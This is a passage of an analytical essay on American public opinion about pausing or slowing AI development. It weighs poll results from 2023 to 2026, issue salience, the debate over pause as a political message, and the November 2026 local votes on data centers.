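The slowdown result has a smaller margin above 50%. Averaging the two regulation statements and counting people with no opinion gives about 60% support. If the risk framing also added eight points among those with an opinion, support would be about 53% without it. These corrections may overlap, since people who agree easily may also be more easily influenced by context, so 53% is a rough and fairly pessimistic estimate. It does not allow for the larger overlaps that the raw answers might reveal.

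The majority for a slowdown disappears in some questions that let people choose the present pace. In Public First's March 2023 poll, which AI Impacts lists, 33% wanted to slow AI development, 39% wanted it to continue at about the same pace and 11% wanted to accelerate it. The AIMS pace question was more favourable to the advocates, with 48.9% saying "too fast" and 30.0% saying "fine". In both polls, far more people leaned towards slower development than towards faster.

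## How much such majorities count in politics

If 50% to 60% of Americans would support a six-month pause when asked by a neutral pollster, politicians would still want to know how much those people care and whether any of them would change their vote over it. A person can support a policy when a pollster raises it, never think about it otherwise, and choose candidates for other reasons. The AIMS supplement measured only what people said when asked, so evidence of how much they care and whether it would affect their votes has to come from elsewhere.

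### Salience

In September 2023, after collecting 28 surveys from that year, AI Impacts concluded that fewer than 1% of people considered AI the most important political issue. When pollsters listed AI beside other threats, people were more concerned about nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. The AI risks people had in mind were mostly misinformation, automation and surveillance. Losing control of AI, which worries many pause campaigners most, was less salient.

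The figure of under 1% comes from Gallup, which regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words and sorts the answers into categories. Three years later it has hardly moved. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table, the category nearest to AI, "advancement of computers/technology", was below 0.5% from May to July 2026 and at 1% in August and September. Gallup has no separate category for AI, so it may have counted an answer like "AI taking our jobs" under unemployment. But the true share would have to be many times larger for AI to rank with the issues that decide elections. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters at the November 2026 midterms named the economy as the top issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

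Voters seem much more concerned about AI when a pollster brings it up. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 40% of registered voters thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% thought it very urgent. That same month, less than 0.5% of Gallup's respondents named technology as the most important problem. The two results are compatible, because a voter can find many problems urgent and still name only one as the most important. Together they suggest that support for acting on AI is broad but that few people put it first.

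Low salience affects some of the advocates' claims more than others. Elmore's point that visible support makes a pause look less risky only requires politicians to believe that backing one will lose them few votes. They can believe that even if the issue has low salience, but low salience is a serious problem for the stronger claim that resisting a pause will hurt them at the next election.

### The factory farming comparison

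One reader of Elmore's essay objected that "public support" is ambiguous. The reader pointed out that almost half of US adults had also told pollsters they supported a ban on factory farming, though most of them still buy its products, and concluded that vaguely agreeing with an idea is far from actively supporting a specific policy. The comparison is awkward for AIMS because the factory farming result came from an earlier Sentience Institute survey. When Rethink Priorities repeated that survey with its own questions, it found support close to 15%.

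A researcher from Rethink Priorities replied that the gap between stated and real support should be smaller for AI. Most respondents eat meat, so a ban on factory farming conflicts with what they see as their own interest, whereas a pause on AI does not. Questions about factory farming also invite answers that make respondents look good, because most people think factory farming is bad and know that others think so too. Rethink Priorities had looked briefly for the same tendency in answers about AI and found no sign of it in either direction. The researcher concluded that some questions produce misleadingly high support, even on a well-known survey panel, and that better questions can largely correct the problem.

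The polling on a pause supports this reply. Support for banning factory farming fell by about two thirds when people were asked more careful questions. In the equivalent comparison for a pause, support fell by about a quarter, from 69% in AIMS to 51% when Rethink Priorities included arguments from both sides. Support for a pause is therefore firmer than support for banning factory farming was.

The point about self-interest is less secure. A six-month pause would affect most people little, but an open-ended one might deprive them of better tools and medicines, or shrink their pensions if AI companies' shares collapsed. People who had never used AI tools ranked a pause higher than others did in the Future of Life Institute's survey (2025), a hint that such losses matter. Support might also fail to turn into political action because most adults in that survey expected superhuman AI to arrive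 whatever anybody did, and people seldom campaign against something they regard as inevitable.

### Opinion in 2026

The views recorded in 2023 show no sign of having faded, as they should have by now if they were a passing reaction to ChatGPT and the pause letter. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow.

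This 64% is 15 points higher than the 49% in AIMS, but among respondents who took a view, the rise is only about five points. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99% of the sample, which leaves almost nobody undecided, whereas 18.6% of AIMS respondents said they were not sure. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) is a closer match for AIMS, because Pew also offered "not sure" as an answer.

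| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure | Too fast, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS supplement, May to July 2023 | 48.9% | 30.0% ("fine") | 2.5% | 18.6% | 60% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | None reported | 65% |

The last column was supposed to make the polls comparable, but the two from 2026 still differ by ten points. The share of people who think AI is moving too fast has grown by 5 or 15 points since 2023, depending on which of the two is used. AP-NORC also recruits its panel by random selection, while AIMS relied on volunteers, and a change of panel alone can move a result by several points. More people probably think AI is moving too fast than in 2023, but these polls cannot show how many more.

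CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This result can't be compared with the 49% to show a trend either, because CBS News asked what should happen to AI, and the AIMS question was about how fast it was moving. But Pauketat and colleagues had inferred from AIMS, without asking directly, that the public wanted AI slowed but not stopped, and the CBS News result supports that inference.

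Measuring a trend requires asking the same question in the same way each time. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, compared with 50% a year earlier, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share who said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Both comparisons cover only about a year, but they suggest that concern about AI is stable or growing slowly.

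The ideal test would be to ask the Institute's usual panels the 2023 pause question again. The 2024 and 2025 waves do not seem to have produced a new figure for the pause, since PauseAI was still citing the 2023 figure in January 2026.

The divide between the parties may be changing. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found no difference between Democrats and Republicans in support for a pause. In late May 2026, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought so. President Trump had opposed a slowdown, saying it would give China an advantage, and some Republicans may have followed him. But these figures come from different pollsters, so part of the widening could be due to differences between the polls.

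Neither party has gained an advantage from the issue, so voters unhappy with the pace of AI development would have had trouble deciding which party to vote against. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said that neither could do a good job.

### Pause as a political message

Even people who want AI slowed down disagree about whether to ask for a "pause". Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, drew a lesson from NIMBYs ("not in my back yard"), the residents who block new housing. They ask for homes that are affordable, attractive and harmless to wildlife, and rarely say that they oppose housing. Such demands are hard to argue with, and enough of them can stop a project. Clare thought that pause campaigners should likewise ask for something reasonable in itself, namely that a company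 not release an unprecedentedly large model unless it can prove the model safe.

Several readers of *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* doubted that requiring proof of safety was a different policy from a pause. One wrote that it is "pretty much" a pause if nobody knows how to prove such a model safe. Others thought the analogy with housing was poor, because construction firms are much weaker than AI companies and no foreign rival gains when a suburb rejects a block of flats. They preferred the example of climate protest. Extinction Rebellion demanded that Britain reach net-zero emissions by 2025, and the more moderate target of 2050 became mainstream. The order of events fits Elmore's argument that extreme demands make milder ones look sensible, but it doesn't show that the protesters moved the target. Opponents of nuclear power and solar geoengineering also attacked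 the technology by name, without disguising their aim as a safety standard.

Clare's advice assumes that it is much easier to win support for regulation than for a pause. Rethink Priorities tested something close to this in its 2023 poll. About 70% thought AI should be regulated by something like the Food and Drug Administration, with 21% against, while 51% supported a pause. One of its researchers, who cited these figures in the same discussion, agreed that regulation was more popular but thought the difference smaller than one might imagine. The gap was much wider in AIPI's June 2026 poll, which made people choose and found that they preferred mandatory standards to a ban by three to one. Politicians usually face that kind of choice, because a legislature that passes one bill on a subject seldom passes its rival too, so AIPI's result strengthens Clare's case more than the older poll weakens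 it.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, is harsher. After Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on building data centers, Leicht called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics" in *Press Play To Continue*. He more broadly opposes trying to make AI a prominent political issue at all. In *Seductive Salience*, he argues that politicians attach prominent issues to whatever they were already fighting about. Opponents of corporate power turn AI into a story about corporations, and in a bad economy people blame AI for job losses from any cause. Policy then depends more on the public mood than on the merits of the proposal. Leicht thinks this is tolerable where any push in the right direction helps, but that rules for the most advanced models need precision. He thinks a clumsy version could do more harm than good, for instance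 by encouraging companies to use their best systems privately instead of releasing them.

He therefore wants experts on both sides to settle such rules quietly, before the public takes an interest. He admits that this delays the public's say, but argues that elected representatives are entitled to try a solution and let voters judge the result. His plan also needs companies that are willing to compromise. He concedes that if they spend heavily to block all regulation, it is rational for the other side to go to the public. He also accepts that people who think catastrophe very likely may prefer an unpredictable political fight to a predictable failure. Much of his disagreement with campaigners is about how dangerous AI is and how companies will behave, and polls of the public cannot settle either question.

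*Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, a post from the online discussion among people worried about AI, starts from the same low Gallup figure but is more hopeful. It argues that public hostility could slow AI without Congress passing anything, because hostility emboldens journalists and potential whistleblowers and pushes companies into public commitments that activists, investors and regulators can later use against them. The post adds that a state attorney general or city councillor can win easy approval by restricting AI, so companies that expect this may spend more on safety, or at least on public relations.

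Some of the post's examples are weaker than its argument. Public anger helped to save Obamacare and sink the Keystone XL pipeline, but millions of people cared about those fights, so they offer little evidence about an issue that hardly anyone raises unprompted. The bans on facial recognition in San Francisco and Boston are closer comparisons. The post also calls low salience "the bottleneck" and advises campaigners to raise it by talking about job losses and surveillance, which is what Leicht warns against.

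Both nevertheless think that public opinion is more useful for stopping things than for designing them. Leicht's example is a coalition of artists, populists and safety advocates who agreed on little else but defeated proposals in Congress to bar states from regulating AI. Legally, a pause is closer to designing something, even though it sounds like stopping something and so would seem to suit such a coalition. Somebody has to write a statute, define which systems it covers, enforce it, and probably negotiate with China, which is much more complicated than refusing permission for a building.

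### The data center votes

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry's only win, according to the news site Capital B, was in Harwood, North Dakota. Local campaigners had put these measures on the ballot where feeling was already strong, but opposition was much more widespread. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities, nationally and in every Senate battleground, opposed having a data center built in their community. Data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one.

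So Americans will vote against AI infrastructure as well as complain about AI to pollsters. But a ballot measure, like a poll question, raises the subject for voters and lets them answer without giving up anything on the economy or abortion. Low salience therefore does little harm to a campaign that can get its question onto a ballot. When voters choose between candidates, they have to weigh every issue at once. CBS News found that most people who opposed data centers backed Democrats, but also that most Republicans opposed having one nearby and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Some of those candidates may have opposed data centers too, but the pattern is what one would expect if the issue moved few votes between the parties. The United States has no national referendum, so a federal pause would have to come through elected politicians.

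The votes are even weaker evidence of support for a pause on safety grounds. Opponents of data centers mostly cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so the ballot results do little to confirm the majority in AIMS for banning the largest data centers. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day might still vote against a noisy building nearby, and moving the project to the next county would do little for someone who fears extinction from AI. A company that paid for its own power plant and recycled its water could satisfy many of these voters without making its models any safer.

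The results could still slow AI. Developers need data centers to train advanced models, and if enough towns refuse them, construction will cost more and take longer, whatever the voters' reasons. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* predicted this kind of friction. The results also bear out Leicht's warning, because the public has begun to restrict AI over grievances that have little to do with the risks that prompted the pause letter.
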